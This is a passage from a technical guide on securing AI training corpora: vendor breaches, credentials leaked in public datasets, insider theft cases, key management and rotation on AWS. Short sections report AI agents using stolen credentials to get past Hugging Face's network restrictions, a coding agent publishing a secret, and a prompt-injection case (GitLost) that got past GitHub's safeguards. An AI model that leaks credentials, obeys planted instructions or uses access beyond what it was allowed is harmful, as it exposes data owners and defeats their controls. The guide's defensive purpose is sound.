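Neither account makes clear which of the two incidents exposed the datasets, or how the attackers read them. They may have used internal credentials to have the storage service decrypt the files, or found plaintext on the development machines. Fireworks reported no impact on its products for running and training models, so the attackers may have reached the datasets through internal tools or working copies. Any of these could have happened even if Fireworks encrypted its stored datasets, as it stated.

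Three customers traced losses of their own to Fireworks, as David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, described:

- **Uber** had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's license data there, and Uber's alerts never went off. The breach exposed the records of more than 149,000 people, according to Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*.
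- **Cursor**, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. The bucket held traces, or records of what coding agents had done. Some traces contained credentials that nobody had removed, and these led to a tampered extension in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace.
- **Notion**, a workspace app, had used Fireworks to run AI models and classify how customers used its AI features. Attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

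Uber's and Cursor's experiences show the limits of keeping data in one's own cloud. Both companies controlled the storage, but they had given Fireworks credentials that opened it. Encrypting the records with a key in Uber's own KMS might not have helped, because the key policy would have had to let Fireworks decrypt the records it was working on. A thief with the same credentials could have decrypted them too, unless the policy also checked something else, such as where the request came from.

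David recommends limiting each key given to a vendor to specific data and networks. A network limit would block a thief who tries the credentials from another network, but not one who is already operating from the vendor's machines. Attackers can also break into an approved network. At Hugging Face, the agents used stolen credentials to join the company's private network and get around restrictions on its code repositories.

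Customer-managed keys would have been more useful for datasets stored with Fireworks itself. A customer could have seen each recorded use of its key and withdrawn permission when something looked wrong. But a customer can respond only after it learns of the problem. Notion first heard of the incident on November 2, which was 27 days after Fireworks discovered that its credentials had been misused. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks, and four days later Fireworks told it that attackers might have accessed customer data.

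A customer can limit access without waiting for a warning by letting the supplier decrypt data only while a job is running. Between jobs, someone using stolen credentials would get ciphertext or an error, provided the supplier kept no plaintext copies. This is less useful when the supplier needs the data all day, for example to answer live requests. In that case, the customer's main option is to send less data, for instance by removing names and credentials from records before sending them.

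### Credentials left in public data

The credentials in Cursor's traces are part of a wider problem. Training data often includes code, logs and conversations, and people leave working passwords and keys in all three. Truffle Security, a company that looks for exposed credentials, set out to count how many were in public datasets on Hugging Face.

The company scanned all of them, a total of 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). It searched the files for credentials and checked whether each one still worked. It then used metadata, such as the size of a database or storage bucket, to estimate what some of the credentials could reach, without opening files or reading database rows. It found 221,303 unique live credentials in 6,003 datasets, an average of about 37 per affected dataset (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

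The types most relevant to training data include:

| Live credentials | Number | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases holding about 3.5 TB |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list storage buckets |
| Hugging Face tokens with write access | 237 | Models or datasets their owners could change |
| GitHub tokens with full write access to code | 223 | Repositories their owners could change |

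Many of these credentials protect nothing important. The median MongoDB database held only 2.8 MB, and many database names came from tutorials and hobby projects. But the largest held 617.7 GB, and one credential opened 393 GB of personal information that Ayrey estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

The AWS keys led to at least 185 TB of storage, including 51.7 TB in buckets whose owners had blocked public access. Truffle Security did not try to download anything, and permission to list or measure a bucket doesn't include permission to read its files, so it is unknown how many of the keys could have been used to obtain plaintext. Where an AWS key did allow reading, server-side encryption would have stopped its holder only if the files also needed an encryption key that the holder could not use.

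This is also the easiest of the four paths, because the attacker only has to search public data. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents found on July 10 came from a public dataset of this kind. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens in May.

Deleting a credential from a public dataset is rarely enough. Someone who worked at a Brazilian lending company, or with its systems, pasted code containing an AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and other people's copies of that dataset reproduced the key about 18 times. Deleting the key from the original dataset would not remove it from those copies, but revoking it would make every copy of the key useless.

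Developers can reduce the problem by scanning data for credentials before they store it, publish it or send it to a supplier. Scanners work best on credentials with a recognizable format, so they may miss an ordinary password in a chat. A scan of newly collected data will also find credentials that belong to strangers. The developer can delete its own copies, but only the owner or the service that issued a credential can revoke it, so the developer needs a way to notify them.

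## How insiders and service providers can decrypt without permission

Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to steal. They become a threat when they use that access for something the data's owner did not approve, or use their job's powers to give themselves more access. This section discusses five kinds of insider separately: a researcher who may read the data, an administrator who controls the keys, an engineer who maintains the software that jobs run, an employee of the cloud provider, and a software agent that uses someone else's credentials.

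### Researchers who copy data out

A researcher with permission to read a training corpus gets plaintext on request. Encryption keeps them out of datasets they have no permission to read, and it protects the data if they lose a laptop with an encrypted disk. It can't stop them from saving a shard they were allowed to open and uploading it elsewhere.

The storage log may record the read, but the read will look normal because a permitted role opened a permitted file. If the researcher read the data through a training job, the log shows the job's role, so the owner also needs the record of who submitted the job to identify the researcher. The upload is usually more suspicious than the read. The owner can have researchers work on remote machines that can't send files to personal accounts. The owner can also give each project only the part of the corpus it needs.

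The US case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how an insider can get around monitoring of uploads. Ding took trade secrets about AI hardware and software, not training data. Google had given him access to confidential information because his job included developing software for its supercomputing data centers. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account over about a year. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a specialized network card.

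Google used data loss prevention software, which scans for sensitive information leaving a company's network. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the indictment alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The software missed the PDFs, presumably because it did not recognize them as copies of Google's files.

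| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files, according to the indictment |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account, and a Google investigator later questions him |
| December 8, 2023 | He signs a statement that he has deleted his copies |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| Days later | Google learns that he presented at a Chinese startup program, and locks his laptop remotely |
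| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home and finds the files in an online account |

Google also checked its security cameras and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance while Ding was in China. Anyone checking only the badge logs would have thought Ding was in the United States.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. He was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). At trial, prosecutors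 offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, according to The Wire China.

The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Google did not question the engineer until more than 18 months after the first upload.

Ding's method would not work for a whole training corpus. At about 3,000 characters a page, 10 terabytes of plain text would fill more than 3 billion pages, so a thief would have to transfer a very large amount of data, which is easier to notice. But a few hundred expert-written tasks and their grading rules might fill fewer pages than Ding copied. Limits on transfer size offer little protection for such small, valuable datasets, so the owner must rely more on restricting who can open the files.

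### Other insider cases in court

Other AI companies have accused insiders of theft, but the reported allegations concern code, designs, business documents and email instead of training corpora.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint said Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base", and he soon faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. xAI also sued OpenAI, which it said had encouraged employees to steal. A judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026, without leave to amend it, according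 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She found that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that an engineer named Liu kept his work laptop when he left Apple and found that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He then allegedly downloaded dozens of files about hardware, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the storage service still treated Liu as a permitted user. When someone leaves, the company should revoke their access at the storage service and the KMS, then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

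Suppliers of training data face the same risk. Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor in 2025, alleging that a former Scale manager had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, according to Gizmodo. Senior staff can also be a risk. Hayden AI, which makes software for cities, accuses its former chief executive of taking 41 GB of email, according to Ars Technica's *AI startup sues ex-CEO, saying he took 41GB of email* (2026).

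### Key administrators who grant themselves access

A key administrator can gain permission to decrypt a corpus by adding their own account to the key policy. If they don't have access to the storage, they still can't read the corpus without help from someone who does.

A policy change leaves a much clearer trace than a researcher reading the data, because policy changes should be rare. But the owner has to check the log of changes as well as the current policy. Suppose an administrator adds their account to the policy at 2:00, downloads shards until 2:20 and then restores the old policy. A reviewer the next morning would find the correct policy in place, but the log would show two changes. An administrator who can create grants could also issue a temporary one without changing the policy.

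Separation of duties makes unauthorized decryption harder by ensuring that no one person can both control the keys and read the data. The people who manage keys should have no access to the stored files, and neither they nor the storage administrators should be able to edit the logs. Requiring two people to approve policy changes adds further protection.

### Platform engineers who change a permitted job

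Platform engineers maintain the software that prepares data and trains models. An engineer could copy the corpus by adding a few lines to a cleaning job so that it saves a second copy of each shard after decrypting it. The engineer needs no permission to use the key because the job already decrypts the data.

The KMS log would not reveal the copying, because a job that reads 2 million shards makes the same number of decryption requests whether or not it also copies them. The evidence would be in the source code history, the build service's records, and the logs of wherever the job sent the copies. If the engineer replaces the finished program without changing its source code, the source history won't show the change either. The owner would have to compare the running program's hash with that of the version that reviewers approved.

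A second engineer should therefore review each change, and jobs with access to the corpus should run only software that the build service made from reviewed code. Limiting where a job can write, such as allowing a cleaning role to save files only to the approved bucket, also makes copying harder. However, a dishonest engineer could still hide data in the job's normal output and collect it later.

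### Operators and other service providers

Employees of a cloud provider may be able to reach the disks, the storage service or the machines that run the training job. Encryption at rest stops a technician from reading a disk they remove, but it offers less protection against someone who can change the storage service or who controls the training machine.

An operator who copies plaintext from a machine's memory doesn't need to call the KMS, so the customer may never see a trace of it. Any record would be in the provider's own logs. Customers can ask for independent audits of the provider's staff controls. To rely less on those controls, they can encrypt data before uploading it, keep the key elsewhere, and use trusted execution environments to protect the data during processing.

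Some suppliers receive plaintext as part of the service. A developer that uses an outside AI model to label or rewrite training examples must send them as prompts. TLS encrypts them in transit, but the company that runs the model decrypts them on arrival. If the developer uses a reseller, the reseller can read them too.

To test how well such services protect prompts, the security company Dragos sent about two million, each containing a unique web address and a fake AWS credential. If someone tried a credential, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), at least three providers showed signs of leaking customer data, and none knew until Dragos told them. Dragos also found that sellers in a marketplace where resellers compete on price could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts.

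Data can leak even when a provider promises not to keep it. The leaks at two of the breached providers included some requests marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider does not routinely store prompts. After receiving the findings, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to a particular model. Dragos recommends dealing directly with the company that provides the service. For training examples that would be harmful to leak, a developer can run the labeling model on its own machines.

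### Lawful demands for keys

A court may also order a provider to decrypt data. This is legal, but the data's owner has not agreed to it and may not have the chance to object.

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. The FBI had a search warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam and used the keys to unlock three seized laptops. It was the first known case of its kind, although Microsoft receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*. Microsoft could comply because users had agreed to back up their keys to its cloud automatically, according to OpenText's *AI data security starts with controlling access to your crown jewels*.

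The cipher seems to have been a serious obstacle. A forensic expert at another US agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had stated in a 2025 court document that the agency had no tools to break into BitLocker-encrypted devices, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that governments with poor human rights records could make similar demands.

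The case concerned laptops, and a demand for a training corpus would probably work differently. A KMS is built not to release its wrapping keys, so a court would more likely order the provider to hand over decrypted files than the key. If the files are encrypted server-side under the provider's own key, the provider can decrypt them without the customer's help.

### Choosing who holds the key

Moving the key changes who can receive such an order, and also who might be bribed, threatened or tempted to misuse it:

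| Arrangement | Who could be compelled | Who could be tempted | If the key service fails | If someone deletes or loses the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider manages the key | The provider | The provider's staff | The provider has to restore it | The provider is responsible for recovery |
| Customer controls a key in the provider's KMS | The customer, and possibly the provider | The customer's key administrators and the provider's staff | The provider has to restore it | A customer's mistake can make the data unreadable |
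| Customer keeps the key outside the provider | The customer, or a company that runs its key system | The customer's key administrators and that company's staff | The customer or that company has to restore it | The data is lost unless the customer has a backup key |

The middle arrangement is the hardest to judge because the customer writes the rules for the key, but the provider runs the system that enforces them. Whether a government could make the provider override those rules depends on the country's law and the system's design. OpenText, which sells data security products, recommends this arrangement along with externally held keys and client-side encryption. It argues that under all three, third parties cannot decrypt the data without the customer's participation, even with a subpoena. That claim is too strong when the key stays in the provider's KMS or when client-side encryption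 relies on that KMS.

Keeping the key away from the provider gives stronger protection, but mainly for stored data. When a training job runs on the provider's machines, the plaintext is there too, unless the job runs in a trusted execution environment. A customer that trains continuously would therefore gain much less than one that trains for two weeks and then stores the corpus for a year. A legal order for the data may also go to the customer instead, who would at least know about it and could challenge it.

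The customer also has to keep the key service running. Suppose a training cluster has 10,000 processors that cost $3 an hour each. If the external key service fails for four hours and the job immediately runs out of decrypted data, the customer pays $120,000 for idle processors. Jobs can continue through short outages if they keep data keys in memory for longer, but then they can also keep decrypting after the customer withdraws permission.

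Losing a key can do far more damage, because losing the only copy of a wrapping key has the same effect as deleting every shard it protects. A spare copy reduces this risk but gives thieves another target. One compromise is to split the backup into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild the key. The customer could then recover the key after losing two pieces, but not three, and two people holding one piece each could not steal it.

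For most training data, a customer-controlled key in the provider's KMS is a sensible default because the customer can cut off access without running a key service. An external key makes more sense for data such as medical records, if the customer seriously fears a foreign court order or a dishonest operator and has staff who can keep the key service available. A customer that can't reliably back up its own keys is more likely to lose the data than to protect it.

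### Software agents with borrowed credentials

AI agents that write code or run experiments often use a person's or service's credentials and can expose data without anyone intending to steal it.

In November 2026, Together AI, which runs AI models for customers, disclosed a leak of customers' prompts in *Security event* (2026). The company had collected samples of the prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. While working on one of the company's public code projects, a coding agent published a credential that could open the repository. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), automated scanning found the credential and the company reversed the change, but someone had already used the credential to download the samples.

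The incident exposed stored prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, not a training corpus. But the same mistake could expose a training corpus if the credential belonged to a role that can read it. Server-side encryption would not have stopped someone with a valid credential.

The intruder searched the samples for more credentials and tested some of them. Five were decoys that Dragos had planted during its study. Together AI was still reviewing whether the samples also contained real credentials.

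Together AI responded by moving to credentials that are short-lived or limited in what they can open, and to access without stored keys where possible. It now checks every proposed code change for credentials, which is much safer than scanning after publication because a thief can copy a credential in a moment. It has also changed its rules for coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

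Coding agents have also posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations to public GitHub repositories (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Some leaks come from users' settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users approve a command permanently. The security company Apiiro found that these saved approvals had exposed 2,539 different secrets, including database passwords, in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*).

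An attacker may not need the credential. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them using its own permissions. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, describes an incident called GitLost in which a one-word change to the prompt got past GitHub's safeguards. The harm depended on how much the agent was allowed to access.

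An agent's actions can be hard to trace if it shares an account with a person, because the log shows only that person's name. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the owner can see what it read and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. Its permissions should cover only its task. An agent that labels training examples may need to read a few thousand of them, but it doesn't need the whole corpus or the right to publish code. If separate agents label examples and publish code, one misled or careless agent can't both read the data and post it in public.

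## Deciding how much data each key opens

However carefully an owner chooses who may decrypt, a key or credential will sometimes end up with the wrong person. How the owner divides the corpus among keys determines how much that person can read. The division matters most when nobody notices the theft, which Barker and Barker call the worst form of key compromise. The owner won't revoke a key they believe is safe, so the only limits on the damage are those they set beforehand.

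The owner has to decide how much data to encrypt with each data key and how many data keys to put under each wrapping key.

### NIST's advice on the scope of a key

In the December 2025 draft of its key management guideline, SP 800-57 Part 1 Revision 6, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends limiting how much data is encrypted with each data key, so that one leaked key doesn't expose "vast amounts of information". It gives a single file or disk sector as an example of a limit. NIST also recommends limiting how many keys are encrypted with each wrapping key, but doesn't suggest a number.

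The draft applies the same thinking to a key's lifetime. For stored data, it measures a data key's encryption period by how much data the key encrypts, and a wrapping key's wrapping period by how many keys it wraps. Either key may be used to decrypt for as long as anyone needs the data, which could be many years.

A training corpus can grow quickly, so it is better to replace its wrapping keys after a set amount of data than after a set number of months. Suppose a web crawl adds 5 TB a month and the owner wants no more than 20 TB under any wrapping key. The owner will need a new key every four months, whereas a yearly schedule would put 60 TB under each one. The draft suggests time limits for keys that protect data in transit, from about a day for large volumes to two years for small ones, but these aren't meant for stored shards.

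The revision was still a draft in August 2026, according to a guide updated that month (Encryption Consulting, 2020), and NIST's *News & Updates* had announced no final version by December 2. Revision 5, from May 2020, therefore remains the official text. Among other changes, the draft discusses keys for storage separately from keys for communication, so an auditor who works from Revision 5 may not find the same advice. An owner can still follow the draft's limits now, since giving each key a smaller scope doesn't require new technology.

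### A 400 TB example

Suppose a developer stores a 400 TB corpus in 1 GB shards and gives each shard its own data key, 400,000 in total. The corpus contains 20 equally sized datasets. The developer could encrypt all the data keys with one wrapping key, or use a separate wrapping key for each dataset.

| What the attacker obtains | Data keys exposed | Data exposed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
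| One data key | 1 | 1 GB | 0.00025% |
| Use of one dataset's wrapping key | 20,000 | 20 TB | 5% |
| Use of a single shared wrapping key | 400,000 | 400 TB | 100% |

The table assumes that the attacker can also reach the encrypted shards.

Separate wrapping keys help only if different identities have access to different keys. If the training role can use all 20, a thief who steals that role's credentials can decrypt all 400 TB, just as with a single key. If the role can use only the keys for the six datasets its training run needs, the same theft exposes 120 TB.

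Data keys can also leak several at a time. With client-side encryption, a training machine might hold the data keys for 16 shards in memory while it reads ahead. An attacker who copied them could open 16 GB and collect more keys for as long as the job kept running.

Engineers who encrypt shards themselves may use one data key for a whole dataset so that a job needs only one KMS request to read it. If that key leaked, it would expose all 20 TB, as much as misuse of the dataset's wrapping key would. The data key would also be easier to steal than the wrapping key, because it would pass through the memory of ordinary programs.

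### Where to divide the corpus

A dataset's size is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do. A 50 GB collection of expert-written tasks may be worth more than 20 TB of public web pages. If the two share a wrapping key, anyone allowed to use it for the web pages has one fewer barrier to reading the tasks. The tasks should have their own key, even though they would fill only 50 shards.

Different deletion dates are another reason to encrypt datasets under separate keys. Suppose a developer licenses a news archive until 2028 and encrypts it under a wrapping key used for nothing else. When the license ends, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the archive unreadable, including immutable backups that nobody can delete early. This works only if no other copy of the wrapping key survives and nobody has kept the data keys or the plaintext. Barker and Barker warn that simply deleting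 a key may leave traces of it on the storage medium.

It can also be worth using separate keys for the raw, cleaned and tokenized versions of a dataset. A training role usually needs only the tokenized shards, so it shouldn't be able to use the key for the raw data, which may include names and addresses that the cleaning jobs removed. Giving each version its own key would take 60 wrapping keys for all 20 datasets.

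Backups need to be divided among keys in the same way as the live data. If one backup key protects copies of all 20 datasets, anyone who can use that key and reach the backups can read the whole corpus, however finely the developer has divided the live data.

At some point, adding wrapping keys stops being useful. AWS charges a monthly fee for each customer-controlled key, but the work is usually a bigger problem than the fee. Someone has to write and review a policy for each key, and a mistake in any of the 60 policies could expose a dataset or lock out the jobs that need it. Barker and Barker similarly note that changing keys frequently can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute them by hand. A reasonable approach is to start with one wrapping key per dataset and add more only where the sensitivity, deletion date or permitted users differ.

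### The price in requests and delay

The number of files strongly affects how often a job calls the KMS, because Amazon S3 normally calls the KMS on every request for a file. The number of wrapping keys has little effect.

The next table shows how file size affects one pass through the 400 TB corpus if the KMS charges 3 cents per 10,000 requests and takes 10 milliseconds to answer each one, and if each reader receives data at 1 GB per second. These are illustrative round numbers, and the owner should replace them with its own measurements and the provider's current prices.

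| File size | KMS requests | Cost of requests | Time to read one file without the KMS | Time with the KMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 400,000 | $1.20 | 1 second | 1.01 seconds |
| 10 MB | 40 million | $120 | 10 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| 100 KB | 4 billion | $12,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10.1 milliseconds |

Giving each file its own data key adds almost no delay when the files are 1 GB shards, but it makes reading a 100 KB file take about 100 times as long. A job can hide much of this delay by requesting many files in advance, but a KMS may limit how many requests it accepts. A cluster that reads 10 GB per second needs 10 KMS requests a second for 1 GB shards and 100,000 a second for 100 KB files. If the KMS accepted only 5,000 a second, the cluster would read the small files at a twentieth of its normal speed.

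The number of KMS requests also depends on how a job reads its files. A job that fetches each 1 GB shard in 8 MB pieces makes 125 storage requests per shard, so one pass could lead to 50 million KMS requests instead of 400,000. At the assumed price, that would raise the cost from $1.20 to $150. Fetching each shard in a single request would avoid the increase.

### When the KMS is down

If the KMS becomes unavailable, a job can continue only with the data or keys it already has. A job that reads 1 GB per second and keeps 600 GB of decrypted shards ready can run for ten minutes. To last through a four-hour outage, it would need 14.4 TB of plaintext on its machines.

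With client-side encryption, the job can store data keys instead. Four hours of training would take 14,400 data keys, which at 32 bytes per 256-bit key would fill less than half a megabyte. This makes it easy to prepare for an outage, but the stored keys are also easy to steal. An attacker who takes over one of 100 machines gets the keys to 144 GB if each machine holds only the keys for the shards it will read next, or to 14.4 TB if every machine holds all the keys.

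Whether to store keys for that long depends on the data. Keeping the job running is probably better for public web pages, but the owner of medical records may prefer to let it stop. In either case, each machine should hold only the keys it will need.

Dividing the corpus among 20 wrapping keys limits the damage from mistakes. An administrator who disables the wrong key will interrupt the jobs that use one dataset, not every job in the company. The division doesn't protect against an outage, because all 20 keys become unavailable if they depend on the same KMS. Creating new keys also carries its own risk of mistakes, and Barker and Barker warn that frequent key replacement can be counterproductive when availability is the main concern and replacement is prone to error.

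### Amazon S3 Bucket Keys

Amazon S3 Bucket Keys eliminate most of S3's calls to the KMS by adding a bucket-level key between the wrapping key and the data keys. S3 keeps this key for a limited time and uses it to create a separate data key for each new file. A leaked data key still opens only one file. Someone with the bucket-level key could presumably open every file whose data key came from it, but customers never receive that key, so a thief would have to break into S3 to copy it.

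AWS says the feature has saved customers more than $80 million since its launch at the end of 2020. The table applies the maximum saving of 99% to the small files in the example and shows what the owner gives up in return:

| | Without Bucket Keys | With Bucket Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading 4 billion files once, at the assumed price | $12,000 | As little as $120 |
| When AWS checks a request against the key policy | On every request | When S3 has to call the KMS, at least once per requester |
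| What the KMS log names | The file | The bucket |
| Narrowest scope for a key policy that uses the encryption context | One file | One bucket |

The saving depends on how many identities read the data. According to AWS, S3 treats each role as a separate requester and fetches a key for each. It does the same when one role is used under different sets of restrictions. A company that gives every job its own narrow role will save less than one whose jobs share a broad role. Narrow roles are usually worth the extra cost because they limit what a thief can do with a stolen role.

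Cached keys also make it harder to cut off access. If the owner withdraws a role's permission to use the wrapping key, S3 may keep decrypting files for that role with a bucket-level key it already holds. AWS says S3 stores these keys for a "limited time" but doesn't say exactly how long. An owner who needs to stop a role immediately should also remove its permission to read the bucket.

Some key policies use the encryption context, the label attached to each data key, to let a role decrypt only certain files. Turning on Bucket Keys makes that label identify the bucket instead of the file, so these policies stop working until someone rewrites them, and the rewritten policies can't distinguish between files in the same bucket. An owner who needs that distinction could move the sensitive files to a separate bucket or encrypt them under a different wrapping key. S3 shares a bucket-level key only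 among files under the same wrapping key, so datasets with separate wrapping keys can stay in one bucket and still use Bucket Keys.

Bucket Keys would not be worth using for the example corpus. If jobs read each 1 GB shard in one request, the feature would save at most $1.19 per pass, and the KMS log would no longer record which shards a role had opened. With 4 billion small files, it could save $11,880 per pass. Packing those files into 1 GB shards is worth trying first, because it would save even more and AWS would still check every request against the key policy.

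Bucket Keys make more sense when the software must fetch small files individually, as some image-processing jobs do. The owner can make up for some of the lost detail by turning on the storage service's own access log, which can record reads of individual files.

Turning the feature on affects only new files. AWS recommends leaving older files as they are if jobs rarely read them after the first few days or weeks. Files that jobs will read heavily for years may be worth re-encrypting, and these could well include a training corpus that a developer reuses for successive models.

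### Three operations called rotation

Engineers use "rotation" for three different operations. An owner who orders a rotation after a breach without specifying which one may get the one that takes the least work, which does not protect data already in storage.

| Operation | What it changes | Work for one 20 TB dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new wrapping key | The protection of future shards | Create one key |
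| Rewrapping | The encryption around existing data keys | Process 20,000 data keys |
| Re-encryption | The data keys and the shards | Read and rewrite 20 TB |

The owner can keep the number of data keys under each wrapping key within a set limit by making a new wrapping key, which takes almost no time. The new wrapping key encrypts the data keys for new shards, while the old one stays available to decrypt the data keys for older shards.

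The new key should also have its own policy. Some systems replace the secret inside a key but keep the key's name and permissions, along with the old secret for decrypting older data. Anyone with permission to use such a key can decrypt both old and new shards, so replacing the secret does not reduce what a stolen role exposes.

In **rewrapping**, the KMS decrypts each data key with the old wrapping key and encrypts it again with the new one. The shard does not change, so the work is small. At an assumed 100 keys per second, rewrapping a dataset's 20,000 data keys would take a little over three minutes. The owner needs a record of which wrapping key protects each data key, or some data keys may stay under the old wrapping key.

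**Re-encryption** decrypts each shard and encrypts it again with a new data key. At 1 GB per second, this takes about 5.6 hours for a 20 TB dataset and 4.6 days for the whole corpus. Ten machines, each running at that speed in parallel, could finish the dataset in about 33 minutes if the storage service could keep up. Barker and Barker describe the cost of changing keys as sometimes "painfully high" and give re-encrypting very large databases as an example. They accept that an owner may do better to spend the money protecting a key well enough to use it longer.

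### Choosing the right response to a compromise

The right operation depends on what the attacker obtained and could still use:

| What happened | Response | Data to re-encrypt in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapping key reached its planned limit, with no sign of misuse | Make a new wrapping key | None |
| A thief used a stolen role to download shards through server-side encryption | Withdraw the role's permissions | None |
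| One data key leaked | Re-encrypt its shard | 1 GB, about 1 second |
| A thief had the KMS unwrap data keys for client-side encrypted shards | Withdraw the permission, then re-encrypt those shards | Up to 20 TB, about 5.6 hours |
| A dataset's wrapping key leaked | Make a new wrapping key, rewrap at once, then usually re-encrypt | Up to 20 TB, about 5.6 hours |

None of these responses can protect plaintext that the attacker has already copied, or a shard copied along with its data key.

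Owners are most likely to do unnecessary work when a role is stolen. With server-side encryption, S3 uses the data keys itself and sends the thief only plaintext. Once the owner has withdrawn the role's permissions, and any bucket-level key S3 holds for the role has expired or can no longer be used, the thief cannot decrypt the remaining shards, so re-encrypting 400 TB would take days and add no protection.

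With client-side encryption, the KMS sends data keys to the caller, who can keep them. The owner may be able to tell from the log which data keys a thief requested. If the engineers put each shard's name in the encryption context, the owner can match those requests to shards and re-encrypt only the affected shards. If every request carries the same label, the owner may have to re-encrypt the whole dataset. If a thief requested 300 data keys, that would take 5.6 hours instead of five minutes.

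A leaked wrapping key, which is most likely when the owner keeps the key outside an HSM, is the hardest case to judge. Rewrapping prevents the leaked key from decrypting the data keys now in storage, but it doesn't change the data keys themselves. Envelope encryption stores the encrypted data keys next to the shards, and they are small enough to copy easily. A thief who copied all 20,000 before the rewrapping could decrypt them later with the leaked key and then return for the shards. Rewrapping alone is enough only if the owner is confident that nobody copied the encrypted data keys. Otherwise, it is a quick first step that makes the data safer during the hours it takes to re-encrypt the shards.

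Dividing the corpus among several keys also reduces the work of re-encryption after a leak. If a single wrapping key protected all 400 TB and leaked, re-encrypting the corpus at 1 GB per second would take 4.6 days, and the most sensitive shards might be among the last finished. With a separate key for each dataset, the owner has to re-encrypt only the dataset whose key leaked. If several keys leak at once, the owner can start with the dataset whose exposure would do the most harm.

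The old key has to remain usable during re-encryption. Barker and Barker say the owner must revoke a compromised key and stop encrypting with it, but may continue to decrypt existing data with it under controlled conditions. The owner can restrict the old key to the role that re-encrypts the data, and destroy it once every shard is under the new key.

A compromised key may also have let the attacker plant data. Barker and Barker point out that someone with an encryption key can use it to encrypt false information. If the attacker could also write to the bucket, they may have changed some shards, and re-encrypting those shards under a fresh key would make the altered text look trustworthy. The re-encryption job should compare each decrypted shard with a hash recorded before the compromise and set aside any that don't match.

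On Amazon S3, an owner can re-encrypt files by copying them in place, and one batch job can process billions of them. AWS notes that copying changes a file's last-modified date, which restarts the count for any bucket rule that deletes files after a certain age. Data due for deletion next week could then stay for months. Files larger than 5 GB need a different upload method, which a script written for 1 GB shards may not handle.

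The owner also has to find the old encrypted copies. A bucket that keeps earlier versions of its files will still contain the shards encrypted under their old data keys, and so will any backups. The owner can delete the earlier versions once the new shards pass their checks. An immutable backup can't be deleted until its retention period ends, so the owner can only restrict access to it until then.

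## Guarding against broken ciphers and later decryption

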